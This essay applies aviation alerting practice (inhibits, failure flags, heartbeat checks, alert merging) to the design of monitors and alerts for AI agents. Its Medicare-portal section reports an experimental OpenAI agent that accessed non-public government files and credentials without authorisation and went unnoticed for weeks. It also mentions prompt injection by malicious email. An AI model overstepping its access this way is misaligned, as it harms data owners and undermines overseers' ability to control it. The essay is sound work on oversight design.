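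*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper that draws on other people's research, some of which is only distantly related to agents. For example, its evidence of reduced brain connectivity comes from people writing essays with a language model. The feedback loop is a hypothesis. The paper also doesn't compare a quiet interface with a busy one. Busy interfaces have problems too, since testers approved most of the dangerous commands that Anthropic had planted.

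Mitchell and colleagues argue that people's adaptation to search engines doesn't show that they will adapt to agents, because a search engine returns results for the user to evaluate, while an agent takes actions that the user is supposed to authorise while its plan is still running. They partly accept that better tools will solve the problem, but think that explanations don't help people who have stopped reading them and that organisations also need breaks, rotations and regular practice without AI.

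Those measures need an employer to schedule them, as does the training that Ong and colleagues want for clinicians. For the man with the late invoices, the objection is best read as a reason not to build an interface that depends on him noticing something subtle after three months without a problem.

Some of their other proposals suit a quiet interface well. One is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show all the changes together, so the user reviews related actions once. This gives him real work to look at occasionally, instead of constant prompts or nothing.

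### What silence can mean

The quiet display may be wrong, though all three objections assume it is accurate. A dark panel looks the same whether all is well, something is wrong for which no alert exists, or the alerting system has failed. In Mumaw's accident study, 17 of the 54 failures had no working alert.

People can also misread each other's silence. Norman describes a commuter aircraft that crashed on Cape Cod in 1979. The first officer made nearly all the required calls during the approach, and the captain answered none of them. But the captain, who was also president of the airline, hardly ever answered, so the first officer did not realise that the captain was incapacitated and possibly dead. In an earlier simulator study by United Airlines, captains pretended to be subtly incapacitated during an approach. A quarter of the aircraft hit the ground, and the other pilots took between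 30 seconds and four minutes to recognise and correct the problem.

The captain's silence carried no information because he was always silent. A good alerting system has a milder form of this problem, because the fewer false alarms it raises, the harder it is to notice that it has stopped working. In the month of 2,000 agent actions from the discussion of false alarms, the noisy detector produced 103 alerts. If alerts arrive at random, only about 3% of days pass without one, so a user would probably notice within a day or two that the detector had stopped working. At the rates Anthropic measured for Claude Code's two-stage classifier, the same month has 11 alerts. About 69% of days then pass without one, and there is a nearly 8% chance that a whole week does.

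### Take-off warnings that stayed silent

On 20 August 2008, Spanair flight 5022 crashed while taking off from Madrid, killing 154 of the 172 people on board. The pilots of the MD-82 had not extended the flaps and slats, which give a wing extra lift at low speed. The horn designed to warn them of this mistake did not sound.

Lacagnina (2012), writing for the Flight Safety Foundation, reports that the crew had already abandoned one departure because an external temperature probe read too high. They returned to have the problem fixed, and skipped several checklist items when they taxied out again an hour later.

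The hot probe was disconnected, but it may have been a clue. Its heater should run only in flight, yet it had heated the probe to 104°C on the ground. The take-off warning should work only on the ground. Relay R2-5 was involved in both. La Voz de Lanzarote's *One year since the accident that took the lives of 154 people* says the investigators' provisional report suggested that a fault in this relay could explain both symptoms. If so, the circuits were behaving as if the aircraft were already flying, and the only visible sign looked like a minor temperature problem.

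The relay is only a possible cause of the warning's failure. According to Aviation Safety Network, the final investigation concluded that the reason "could not be reliably established".

The cockpit also displayed the position of the flaps throughout. According to the Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives, three checks should have caught the error, but the crew did not compare the lever with the indicator lights, skipped the flap check while taxiing, and made a last visual check without really checking what the instruments showed. Displaying a state is therefore a weak substitute for an alert, even when two trained people can see the display.

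Another aircraft of the same family had taken off from Lanzarote without flaps or slats the year before, and its warning had also stayed silent. In that case, Spain's accident investigation commission, CIAIAC, was able to trace the failure to a tripped circuit breaker for a ground-control relay, which had left the warning system in flight mode. A tripped breaker shows a white band, but the crew said they had some difficulty finding this one because maintenance staff had handled it so often that the white had turned greyish.

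An earlier example of this pattern is the crash of Northwest Airlines flight 255 at Detroit in 1987. FAA's *McDonnell Douglas DC-9* notes that the plane's voice recorder picked up no take-off warning in the 64 seconds before the stall warning began.

Boeing's 737 MAX lacked an alert for a different reason. The aircraft has two sensors that measure the angle at which air meets the wing, and Boeing intended the message "AOA disagree" to appear on every aircraft when their readings differ. In May 2019, after two fatal crashes, the company acknowledged that the software activated the message only on aircraft whose airline had bought an optional indicator. Boeing's engineers had discovered this in 2017, but after an internal review the company decided that the correction could wait for a later software update. The aircraft on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed in October 2018 with a faulty sensor,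 did not have a working message.

No part had broken on those aircraft. A pilot who believed the message was active could reasonably take its absence to mean that the sensors agreed.

### How aircraft guard against false silence

The simplest defence is a lamp test. FlyByWire Simulations' *Internal Lights Panel*, the documentation for a simulated A320, describes a switch that turns on every indicator light in the cockpit at once. Any button that stays dark has a dead lamp. The test checks only the lamps, though. A lamp will still light up if its sensor is broken or the software never sends it a signal.

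A functional test goes further by creating the condition, or imitating it, and checking that the alert appears. How often somebody does this matters a great deal. If an alert fails at a constant rate λ, and a test every T hours reveals the failure, then, as long as λT is small,

share of time the alert is dead without anyone knowing ≈ λT / 2

Suppose a warning horn fails once in 10,000 hours on average. Testing it every 10 hours leaves it broken without anyone knowing 0.05% of the time, and testing it every 1,000 hours raises this to about 5%. Euroresidentes' *Spanair did not apply routine safety checks on warning systems* reports that the manufacturer wanted the alarm systems checked at the start of the day and at every stopover, and that Spanair did not do this before each flight. A check before flight 5022 would have helped only if the fault was already present by then, which nobody established.

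Instruments can also display a failure flag, a mark that appears over a reading that may no longer be reliable. On many older instruments, an electric current holds the flag out of sight, so it drops into view when the power fails. The normal display therefore requires a continuous signal, and losing that signal produces a visible warning. A warning horn lacks this safeguard, because it is silent both when nothing is wrong and when it has no power.

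A quiet display helps only if designers have considered that the alert itself might fail. Under paragraph 7 of the FAA's advisory circular, they should analyse the failure of a system together with the failure of its alert, including any single fault that could cause both. They should consider malfunctions as well as complete losses, and assess how much safety margin is lost if the whole alerting system stops, if it malfunctions, or if one alert fails to appear when its condition occurs. The alert's reliability has to roughly match the safety requirements of the function it protects. Designers should also rule out misleading alerts, such as an engine fire warning that a pilot could take to mean the wrong engine.

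If the crew forgets the flaps on one flight in 100,000 and the horn is broken 0.05% of the time, both happen on about one flight in 200 million, provided the two faults are independent. If they share a cause, the true rate can be much higher. For example, an interruption that makes a crew rush the flap check may also make them skip the horn test.

### An OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal

In June 2026, an experimental OpenAI model had to find out how much the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in communities in Victoria, Australia. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model had difficulty obtaining the figures and then took unauthorised actions to get non-public material.

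Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) gives the timeline from documents tabled in the Australian parliament. The agent first tried and failed to reach non-public data at a national health statistics institute. Between about 4 and 5 a.m. on 19 June, Australian time, it got into a Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia, a government agency, and retrieved public and non-public files. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later, after a retrospective review of "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". The company began that review after a separate incident involving the AI company Hugging Face.

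The agency had not noticed the breach either, and Prime Minister Anthony Albanese says in Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) that the investigation will also examine why government systems failed to detect it. OpenAI emailed Services Australia on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff found the message in a daily check almost 36 hours later. The email said there was no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, but by the end of the month, according to Anews, OpenAI was saying that the model had accessed them.

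For eight weeks, then, the lack of alerts at OpenAI did not show whether the model was behaving normally. There would have been no alert if the model was simply completing its research, if the company had no check for this behaviour, or if it had a check that failed. In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologises for both the access and its handling of the response, and Anews reports that the company has since added network restrictions and monitoring.

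This was a failure of OpenAI's own monitoring during internal training and evaluation, and OpenAI had far more expertise and data than an ordinary user who starts a task and looks away. It is still a clear example of Norman's problem, because the model worked around an obstacle and only the workaround was abnormal.

### What a quiet agent display needs

An agent that shows little while it works must give its user another reason to trust that no alert means no problem. The simplest is a heartbeat, a regular signal that the agent and its monitor are still running. The signal should go to another piece of software, which alerts the user if it stops, much as a failure flag drops when the current fails. The user shouldn't receive the heartbeat itself, because the dark cockpit removes routine messages that all is well. The receiving software should run on a different machine, because otherwise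 a laptop losing power would stop it along with the agent and the monitor.

The heartbeat signal should come from the monitor's checking, because a separate timer can keep running after the monitor has frozen. A more useful signal includes the time of the last action the monitor checked. Something is wrong if the agent has acted since then and the monitor hasn't caught up.

OpenAI's model would have sent regular heartbeats throughout the breach. To find out whether a monitor still detects harm, somebody has to test it with a harmful example. Mitchell and colleagues suggest "canaries", known errors planted in an agent's output to see whether the human reviewer catches them, and impossible tasks to see whether the agent reports that it couldn't do them. The same method works on a monitor. Once a day, the software could give it a simulated public post containing a fake access key and confirm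 that an alert arrives. The test should cover the whole alert route, including the notification service, without waking the user every time.

The user also needs a readable summary of the agent's current state, which serves as the instrument panel. For the invoice task it might read "Chasing late invoices, 9 of 14 sent, 2 held for you, last action 14:32". It should also show any disabled check, just as a white light marks a switch out of position. The software should build this summary from records of what the tools did, because the agent's own description can be wrong. The Spanair crew's experience is a reason not to expect too much of the summary, but a user who does look at it can step in before any alert threshold is crossed.

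When the work is over, the user needs a digest. Sheridan's scale of automation, which Dekker and Woods reproduce, distinguishes between machines that always report what they have done, those that report only if asked, and those that decide whether to report. An agent that writes its own summary and chooses what to leave out is uncomfortably close to the third kind. A better digest has a fixed part that the agent can't edit, listing every message sent, every file changed or deleted and every payment made, with similar items grouped together. The agent's commentary can go alongside it. Mitchell and colleagues propose checking such summaries against the raw logs for discrepancies.

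Taylor wanted his assistant to mark the especially good exceptions as well as the bad ones, which is useful advice for agents too. A job that normally takes an hour but finishes in four minutes is worth checking, because the agent may have found a better method or skipped most of the work.

Finally, the user should be able to see what the software is monitoring. Pilots learn during training which conditions have alerts, but an agent's user has to guess, and will probably assume the software monitors more than it does. Before the invoice job starts, the screen could show that the user will get an alert if the agent emails anyone outside the customer list or spends over the limit, and that nothing checks whether a customer has already paid. Knowing about the missing check might have prompted the user to look through the payments before lunch.

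Such a list has to come from the checks that are actually running. A list based on the design would have wrongly included Boeing's message. The list must also be short, since nobody will read forty items before starting a small task. The two or three gaps most relevant to the job help the user more than a full inventory of what works.

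## Holding back alerts during critical phases

A dark panel usually means that nothing is wrong. During take-off and landing, however, an aircraft may delay the alert for a fault it has already detected, because its designers decided that the crew would be safer learning of it a little later. Engineers call this inhibiting the alert. It differs from clearing an alert, which is when the crew remove a message that has already appeared.

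### What justifies an inhibit

Paragraph 8d of the FAA's advisory circular recommends an inhibit in three situations:

- The alert could cause a hazard if it distracted the crew or if they responded to it.
- The crew do not need the information.
- One higher-level alert can replace several that follow from the same fault.

Responding to an alert can itself be a hazard, because a pilot who reacts to a chime just before lift-off can do more damage than the fault that triggered it.

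Software applies most inhibits automatically, based on measurements such as speed and height. Manual inhibits cover situations the software can't recognise. The FAA's example is a crew who plan to land with a different flap setting than usual. They know the landing configuration alert would be wrong, so they need a way to stop it in advance. While they are inhibiting the alert, the cockpit should show a "clear and unmistakable indication" that they have done so. Otherwise they could easily forget, and later take the silence to mean that the configuration was correct.

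Under paragraph 8a, the manufacturer's documentation should also include analyses and tests showing that delayed or inhibited alerts do not harm safety. Paragraph 13 adds that the manufacturer should evaluate inhibits for particular phases of flight and check how easily the crew can reach the controls for them. Consumer software has no comparable requirement. Users can mute a notification with one tap, and nobody has to work out what they might miss.

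### An Airbus take-off

On an A320, the main inhibit on alerts begins at 80 knots on the runway and ends at 1,500 feet above the ground or two minutes after lift-off, whichever comes first, according to *Rejected Take Off*, FlyByWire's guide for users of an A320 simulator. A pilot in the forum thread *company policy during take off* quotes an Airbus training manual that gives the same speed and height.

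The inhibit is timed around the captain's decision to stop or continue the takeoff. The critical speed for that decision is V1, the highest speed at which the crew can begin to stop and still expect to stay on the runway. V1 depends on the aircraft's weight, the runway and the weather, and might be 140 knots, for example.

| Stage of take-off | Alerts | Captain's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Below 80 knots | Normal | Seriously considers stopping |
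| 80 to 100 knots | Many held back | Seriously considers stopping for an alert that still appears |
| 100 knots to V1 | Many held back | Stops only for a major problem |
| V1 to 1,500 feet | Many held back | Continues |
| Above 1,500 feet, or two minutes after lift-off | Released | Deals with the fault in flight |

Suppose one of the fans that circulate cabin air fails at 110 knots during the takeoff roll. The crew see and hear nothing about it until they have taken off and climbed through 1,500 feet, when the message appears. If the climb is slow, the two-minute limit releases the message anyway, so the crew never wait much longer than two minutes.

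Engine fires and engine failures still produce an alert during the take-off run. The Airbus manual tells crews to treat any warning they receive during the inhibit as significant, because the system is holding back many others. The display also shows "T.O INHIBIT" in magenta, although FAA guidance calls for an indication only when the crew have inhibited something manually.

An inhibit can hold back the attention-getting parts of an alert while still displaying the information, as on Boeing's 757. From the moment the pilot raises the nose until the aircraft reaches 400 feet or 20 seconds pass, whichever comes first, a fire doesn't trigger the bell or the master warning lights, but the text message still appears. If the fire is still burning when the inhibit ends, the bell and lights come on immediately.

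Early in the take-off run, stopping is often the right choice. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes a British Airways Boeing 777 that was accelerating at Las Vegas when its crew heard a bang. The aircraft veered left, an aural "engine fail" alert sounded, and the captain began to stop the aircraft at about 77 knots.

### Why stopping can be worse than flying on

With steady braking, the distance an aircraft needs to stop grows with the square of its speed:

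stopping distance = speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Stopping from 140 knots therefore takes about three times as much runway as stopping from 80. The aircraft has also used much more of the runway to reach the higher speed, and at 140 knots it covers about 72 metres every second. A captain who spends two seconds reading a message about a cabin fan has nearly 150 metres less runway to stop on.

*Rejected Takeoff*, from the online aviation safety reference SKYbrary, notes that a crew can stop successfully from V1 in all but exceptional cases. The risk grows as the speed approaches V1, so crews usually stop at high speed only for major malfunctions. The training slides in ICAO's *Takeoff Safety* list many reasons to stop at low speed, including system failures, burst tyres and unusual noises. For high speed, they list only an engine failure, a fire, or an aircraft that is unsafe or unable to fly.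 The slides also review 97 accidents and incidents in which crews rejected a take-off, and class 82% as avoidable.

A cabin fan is an easy case because the aircraft flies well without it, but other alerts are harder to sort. Runik, of the training company FlightSafety, told AIN (2015) that 43 red or amber alerts get through the take-off inhibit on the Citation Mustang, a small and fairly simple business jet. One is for the loss of both generators, although both engines are still turning and the aircraft can still fly. Another is for a failure of the anti-skid system, which keeps the wheels from locking under heavy braking. The stopping distance is calculated with anti-skid working, so a stop without it is more dangerous than the crew had planned for.

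A crew could easily react to such an alert by stopping. If people learn that only important alerts get through, they may also assume that all of them call for the same drastic response. The alert's text or the crew's training has to correct that assumption. An agent's user has no training, so the text has to do so.

Inhibits can also fail by holding back too much. *Flight Deck Crew Alerting*, an analysis of voluntary incident reports in a NASA database, identified inhibit logic as one of six main problem areas in cockpit alerting. Later accidents show more precisely how inhibit logic fails.

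### The Potomac collision

On 29 January 2025, an American Airlines regional jet descending to land at Reagan National Airport in Washington collided with a US Army helicopter over the Potomac River. All 67 people on the two aircraft died.

The jet had a collision-avoidance system that exchanges signals with nearby aircraft. It first gives a traffic advisory, with a voice saying "Traffic, traffic". If the danger grows, it gives a resolution advisory, which is a command such as "Climb, climb". Although both are called advisories, the first corresponds to a caution and the second to a warning.

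Near the ground, the system holds back the more urgent of the two. NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives the heights:

| | Descending | Climbing |
|---|---|---|
| No manoeuvre commands | Below 900 feet | Below 1,100 feet |
| No spoken traffic alert, though yellow text still appears | Below 400 feet | Below 600 feet |

The jet's crew heard "Traffic, traffic" about 20 seconds before the collision. They were busy with the approach and had been trained not to manoeuvre on that alert alone. The aircraft kept converging, but the collision avoidance system gave no command to manoeuvre because the jet was below 900 feet. NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) confirms that the system worked as designed.

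Early versions of the system gave arriving pilots manoeuvre commands because of aircraft waiting on the ground to depart. The height limits prevented these nuisance alerts by blocking the commands at low height. Newer transponders, the radio devices that answer the system's signals, can report whether an aircraft is on the ground, so the system can filter out much of this traffic directly. But according to the NTSB, the heights were never adjusted.

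A newer collision-avoidance system, ACAS Xa, would not have solved the problem by itself, because its designers kept the same limits. In simulations of the accident, it gave the traffic alert about eight seconds earlier but still gave no command. When the NTSB changed the simulated system to allow commands down to 300 feet, the risk of a near-collision fell by more than 90%. That figure depends on pilots obeying the command, which is a reasonable assumption here because the airline trained its crews to follow such commands promptly even when they conflicted with a controller's instructions.

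The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the FAA's placement of a helicopter route close to the runway's approach path, the agency's failure to act on warnings about it, and an over-reliance on pilots seeing and avoiding each other, rather than to the inhibit. The helicopter was also above the maximum height for its route. The NTSB listed the limits of the alerting systems on both aircraft among the contributing factors.

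In a letter to the FAA, NTSB (2026) recommended studying whether the inhibit heights in ACAS Xa can be safely lowered. If they can, it wants the FAA to require the change on all aircraft that must carry a collision avoidance system. It also wants new aircraft to have ACAS Xa and older ones to be retrofitted with it. Studying the heights first is sensible, because an unnecessary command a few hundred feet above a runway could cause an accident. In its analysis of the ALERT Act, a House bill, NTSB objected that the bill requires the study but passes the results to a committee and does not require the retrofit.

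With the command blocked, the crew had only "Traffic, traffic", which gives no direction, so they would have had to look down at a display, find the helicopter's symbol, and then search for it outside in the dark. In another simulation, a system that announces position would have given "Traffic, 12 o'clock, low, three miles, descending" 59 seconds before the collision and a second alert at 35 seconds. The NTSB recommends adding this information to the spoken alert. If a designer inhibits the most useful alert, the remaining one has to give enough information to act on.

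Agent developers are likely to repeat the mistake made with the heights. Suppose a company mutes an alert about unusual file access because its detector flags too many harmless backups. Six months later, a better detector can recognise backups, but the mute remains because nobody remembers why it was added. The remedy is to record the reason for the mute and retest it whenever the detector changes.

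### The stall warning on Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, Air France flight 447, an Airbus A330, lost reliable airspeed readings over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilot flying pulled the nose up until the aircraft stalled, and it crashed, killing all 228 people on board. In a stall, the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover.

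*A332, en-route, Atlantic Ocean, 2009* reports that the stall warning on Air France flight 447 sounded continuously for 54 seconds and then stopped, although the aircraft was still fully stalled. In a note reproduced in ATC Network's *Initial accident investigation report on the Airbus A330-203 flight AF 447*, the BEA, France's accident investigation bureau, explains that when the measured speed is below 60 knots, the aircraft's systems treat the angle between the wing and the airflow as invalid and ignore it. The stall warning needs that angle, so it stopped.

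Later the pilot correctly pushed the nose down. The angle of attack decreased, the measured speed rose enough to become valid again, and the stall warning came back. A pilot who judged his actions by the warning would have concluded that lowering the nose had caused the stall.

This check tested the quality of the data, not the phase of flight, but it had the same effect as an inhibit. The designers presumably didn't expect an airliner to be in the air with a measured speed under 60 knots, so the check removed the warning in an extreme condition where the crew badly needed it.

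How much this affected the outcome is uncertain. The crew had already failed to respond correctly to nearly a minute of continuous warning, and Flying reports that the BEA's final report concentrated on training and on what the crew expected. But the BEA also recommended a review of how the stall warning works at very low measured speeds. In a 2012 forum discussion of that recommendation with DozyWannabe, Owain Glyndwr quoted a European certification rule that a stall warning, once started, must continue until the angle of attack falls back to roughly where the warning began. He argued that this would effectively rule out any cut-off based on speed.

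An agent's monitor can easily have the same flaw. Suppose the monitor skips log entries it can't read. If the agent starts running strange commands that produce unreadable entries, the alert disappears. When the user stops the agent, the log becomes readable again and the alert returns, which wrongly suggests that stopping the agent was a mistake. A monitor should keep an alert active until it has evidence that the condition has ended, and treat missing data as unknown. Hossain and colleagues' monitor already has a result for unknown cases.

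### Pilots who silence terrain alerts

Terrain warning systems alert pilots flying towards the ground. AIN's *FAA Warns about Muting Aural Alerts* (2023) reports that accidents in which jets under the crew's control fly into terrain have declined significantly since these systems arrived in the 1970s. But some pilots have good reasons to fly low. A pilot following a valley in clear weather, with the hills in sight, may get repeated nuisance alerts, so most systems have a switch to silence the alerts.

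Leaving terrain alerts off as the weather worsens has caused some accidents, according to a 2023 FAA notice that Phelps quotes in *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts*. In the notice, *Terrain Awareness and Warning Systems (TAWS) Nuisance Alerts*, the FAA also warns of complacency from "routine use" of the switch that turns the alerts off.

The manual for one of Garmin's navigation units describes three safeguards for when pilots turn off terrain alerts. The display shows "TER INHB", some of the alerts stay on, and restarting the unit restores the rest. The manual also tells pilots to "always remember to enable the system when appropriate". Relying on pilots to remember is the weak point, since a pilot who sees the same label on every flight will probably stop noticing it.

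Vertical's *FAA notice returns attention to TAWS nuisance alerts* describes the FAA's slow response to a request from the NTSB. The NTSB had asked it to work with small commercial operators such as Hageland, an Alaskan airline, on procedures for when to test the alerts, silence them and turn them back on. In 2021 the FAA was preparing a stronger safety alert for mid-2022, but it never appeared. The FAA instead issued a notice of less than two pages, mainly asking operators to review their training.

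An agent's user may also have a sensible reason to turn off alerts, such as testing the agent on dummy files in the morning. If alerts are still off when the agent works on real files that afternoon, a label in the corner of the screen offers only modest protection, because the user may not be looking. The mute should expire when the job ends or the agent moves to a new folder or account, since the original reason no longer applies after those changes.

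### Four combinations of user and agent

During take-off, the pilots are fully occupied with flying just as the aircraft nears the point where it can no longer safely stop. Because these two conditions coincide, a single alert inhibit based on the aircraft's speed and height suits both.

An agent's critical phases are usually unrelated to its user's and may come at any point in the user's day. The agent is in a critical phase when it is about to take a step that nobody can undo, such as sending a contract or deleting the only copy of a file. The user is in one when an interruption would do harm or get a poor answer, for example while driving, sleeping, or giving a presentation.

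In a cockpit, only the alert can be delayed, but software can usually pause an agent before its next action and leave the user undisturbed while the agent waits.

| User | Agent | What the software should do |
|---|---|---|
| Free | Doing routine work | Deliver warnings and cautions. Keep advisories for the display or the digest. |
| Free | About to take an irreversible step | Pause before the step and deliver the question. Hold back unrelated alerts, except warnings, until the user has answered. |
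| Occupied or asleep | Doing routine work | Deliver warnings. Hold cautions that can wait until the user is free. |
| Occupied or asleep | About to take an irreversible step | Pause before the step and hold the question. Deliver it only if the pause would itself do serious harm. |

"Free" here means an interruption would do little harm, wherever the user is. Someone at home with a phone may be free, while a programmer giving a live demo on the same screen as the agent is occupied.

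Suppose the user is in a meeting when the agent chasing invoices decides to send a final demand that threatens legal action. An ordinary approval prompt would buzz his phone, and he might approve the letter without reading it. Under the last row of the table, the software holds the letter, lets the agent continue with other work, and asks for his approval after the meeting. Delaying a final demand by an afternoon does almost no harm.

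The second row is most like a take-off. The user is looking at an important question, and a budget message could distract him or get mixed up with it. That message can wait a minute, as the cabin fan alert did.

The published access key from the earlier table of agent events is a warning in every row, because pausing the agent doesn't make the key safe. The software should wake a sleeping user for this, but probably shouldn't interrupt one who is driving. In that case it should alert someone else with access to the account, if there is one.

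### How long an alert can wait

The FAA's duty to show that a delayed alert does no harm becomes a simple test for agents. The software can hold an alert if

longest possible hold + time the user needs to respond < time left to act

Suppose an agent will reach its spending limit in three hours. The user's meeting ends in one hour, and he needs ten minutes to read the message and raise the limit, so the alert can wait. If he has instead just gone to bed for eight hours, the alert fails the test, but at worst the agent stops at its limit and loses some hours of work. Most people would prefer that to a call at 2 a.m., so failing the test only means that somebody has to weigh the harm from the delay against the interruption.

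The test requires a maximum hold time, and "until the user is free" does not set one, because meetings run over and people leave their phones on silent all weekend. An Airbus that climbs slowly might take a long time to reach 1,500 feet, but the two-minute limit ends the hold anyway. An agent's inhibit needs a time limit too. When it expires, the software should deliver the alert or pause the agent. The escalation design should cover what happens if the user still does not respond.

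When the inhibit ends, the software should drop alerts for conditions that have resolved themselves, such as a website that was down for ten minutes. It should keep the alert for an email sent to the wrong customer, even if every later step succeeded, because that error, unlike an engine fire, can't resolve itself.

Detecting the user's phase is the least reliable part of the scheme. An aircraft can measure its speed and height, but a calendar contains only what people entered in it, and a meeting marked "busy" could be a funeral or a weekly call that can be interrupted. The user can supply some of this information, for example by asking the agent not to disturb him before three o'clock. When the phase is unclear, the agent can pause before irreversible steps, on the assumption that the user is occupied, but still deliver warnings. Either choice does fairly little harm if the guess is wrong.

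Mistakes about the agent's phase do more harm. If the software wrongly classes an irreversible step as routine while the user is occupied, the agent takes the step without pausing and the software also delays the alert about it. It is therefore safer to add pauses first, check that they come before the steps that matter, and only then hold back cautions.

### When a pause does damage

Pausing an agent can also cause harm. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025) examined the interfaces of 22 agent systems in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*. They point out that a stop button must handle actions already in progress. The agent could abort immediately or finish its current step, and it may need a safe way to undo what it has done.

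For example, an agent moving 400 customer records from an old database to a new one can safely pause before the first record moves. A sudden stop after 200 may leave some customers in both databases and some orders attached to neither. The job has something like a V1, after which finishing is safer than stopping for a minor fault.

The take-off rules apply quite well here. The software should flag every doubt, however small, before the transfer starts. During the transfer it can queue minor problems, such as a badly formatted telephone number, and stop only for something serious, such as records going to the wrong company. If the user presses stop halfway through, the screen should show what state the data would be left in and offer to finish the current batch or reverse it. Better still, the developer can build the transfer so that it either completes or leaves the old database untouched,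 which makes it safe to stop at any point.

### Watch mode

An inhibit removes demands on a busy person's attention during a critical phase, but some agents add them. Feng and colleagues found that OpenAI's Operator and ChatGPT agent have a watch mode, which requires the user's direct supervision while the agent works in a sensitive place, such as a bank's website or an email account. If the user can't supervise because he is asleep or in a meeting, watch mode amounts to a pause.

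Feng and colleagues identify several limits. The software must recognise sensitive situations reliably, because it won't ask for supervision in the ones it misses. If it asks too often, constant handovers interrupt the work. People who are required to watch may still not pay attention. They compare this to Tesla's driver-assistance system, whose drivers must keep their hands on the wheel but can still become inattentive. Their paper analyses designs and includes no user experiment, so it doesn't show how often these problems occur. In Anthropic's study, however, testers approved most of the dangerous commands even though they were sitting at the screen.

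Requiring supervision based on which website the agent is using also makes the watching longer and duller than necessary. An agent may spend twenty minutes on a bank's website reading old statements and ten seconds making a transfer, and only the transfer is critical. The most intense part of take-off lasts a couple of minutes for a pilot, which people can manage. Watch mode would probably work better if the agent read the statements and prepared the transfer alone, then called the user for the last ten seconds, showing the amount and recipient and holding back every other notification until the user had finished.

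## Handling several alerts at once

The systems in an aircraft depend on each other, so one fault can set off a dozen alerts within seconds. If a generator stops, the pumps, heaters and computers it powers may stop too, and each may have its own alert. Other industries have the same problem on a larger scale. *Sorting the Wheat from the Chaff* (Stanton et al.) cites an estimate of 50 to 300 alarms a minute during a major incident at a nuclear power station, which leaves an operator at most 1.2 seconds for each alarm.

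Unlike a mechanic, who can take a broken machine out of service to look for the fault, pilots have to keep the aircraft flying while they work out which alert indicates the cause and which ones indicate only its effects.

### An electrical failure, step by step

Suppose one electrical bus, a shared supply line, powers a fuel pump, a window heater and a cabin fan. If the bus loses power, all three stop. That makes four abnormal conditions, and each could trigger a caution.

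The crew should hear only one sound at a time. The FAA recommends letting each sound finish before the next begins, unless a more urgent alert needs to interrupt it. If an engine catches fire while the caution tone for a failed electrical bus is playing, the fire warning cuts the tone off. The caution can sound again afterwards if the bus still has no power. When both conditions need immediate awareness and the interrupted alert affects safety, the aircraft must have another effective way to present that alert.

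On the display, the fire goes above the bus fault because warnings rank above cautions. Within a tier, the crew must be able to pick out the most recent or the most urgent alert, for example because it is at the top. These may be different alerts, since the fan may have stopped last but the fuel pump matters more. The FAA wants manufacturers to evaluate the order they choose and document their reasons for it.

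The software can then merge the four cautions into one. To do this, it needs a map of which equipment depends on which bus. When the pump stops, the software checks whether the bus has power. If the bus is dead, the software lists the pump as lost equipment under the bus fault. Otherwise, the pump gets its own caution.

Merging alerts saves the crew reading time and can spare them useless steps. A checklist for a failed pump might have them switch it off and on again, which won't help if the pump has no electricity. But some effects need their own alert even when the cause is known. If the engine's other fuel pump had already failed, the engine might soon run out of fuel, and a line in a list would be too weak a signal.

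The alert should also lead the crew to the right checklist, and some aircraft display it automatically. If several alerts bring up several checklists, the crew must be able to see easily which one to do first. The FAA expects certification tests to verify that each alert directs the crew to the correct procedure. Similarly, an agent's alert can include a link, ideally to the screen where the user can fix the problem. The software, not the agent, should supply that link from a fixed list, because a malicious email could trick the agent into linking to a fake sign-in page.

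Aircraft sometimes get new equipment whose alerts can't be integrated into the central alerting system. The FAA then permits a separate set of sounds, provided someone works out how the new alerts rank against the old ones. The installer may have to demonstrate likely combinations of alerts. A person who runs agents from three companies has three separate alerting systems, and usually nobody has ranked their alerts against each other.

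### Clearing a message and getting it back

Clearing an alert removes its message from the screen but does not fix the fault. Once the crew have done all they can about a dead electrical bus, its message is mostly a distraction, and clearing it makes the next alert easier to notice.

Paragraph 9 of the FAA's circular sets two conditions for clearing and storing messages. If the fault persists, the crew should be able to recall a message they have acknowledged and cleared. They also need a way to know that the system has stored messages, from an indication on the display or through their normal procedures.

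Pilots can reasonably rely on procedures, because a crew that always recalls stored messages before an approach will find the bus fault again. An agent's user has no such routine, so the screen has to show something like "2 unresolved problems hidden". On a phone, swiping away a notification may remove the only visible trace of a problem. The software should record that the user has seen the alert but keep the unresolved problem listed on every device.

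### Qantas Flight 32

On 4 November 2010, an Airbus A380 was climbing out of Singapore with 469 people on board when a turbine disc in its second engine burst. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), fragments went through the left wing and damaged about 650 wires. The damaged wires were in two bundles, one along the front of the wing and another under the fuselage that included backup wiring for some of the same systems.

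The crew later recalled 17 kinds of message, several of which covered more than one alert. They concerned the engines, two hydraulic systems, two electrical buses, the flight controls, brakes, landing gear and fuel, among other things. The bureau reconstructed the sequence from recorded data and the crew's memories:

| Time since the first message | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The display shows a turbine overheat in engine 2 |
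| 22 seconds | Nearly all the alerts reset, then return 27 seconds later |
| 9 to 11 minutes | The crew open the engine and hydraulic pages to check whether the alerts are believable |
| 17 minutes | The aircraft enters a holding pattern |
| 36 minutes | The crew reach the end of the messages, and the status page appears |
| 44 minutes | They start the auxiliary power unit to try to relieve the electrical problems |
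| 1 hour 46 minutes | The aircraft lands |

According to the bureau, all the initial procedures took about 50 minutes. The crew had told air traffic control they would need about 30.

The crew coped partly by giving themselves time. The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so they chose to hold near the airport, and they kept reviewing that decision. The captain flew on autopilot while the first officer worked through the messages. ECAM, the Airbus central alerting system, presented the most important procedure first and would interrupt it if a more important one came up. The first officer read each step aloud, carried it out and marked it complete.

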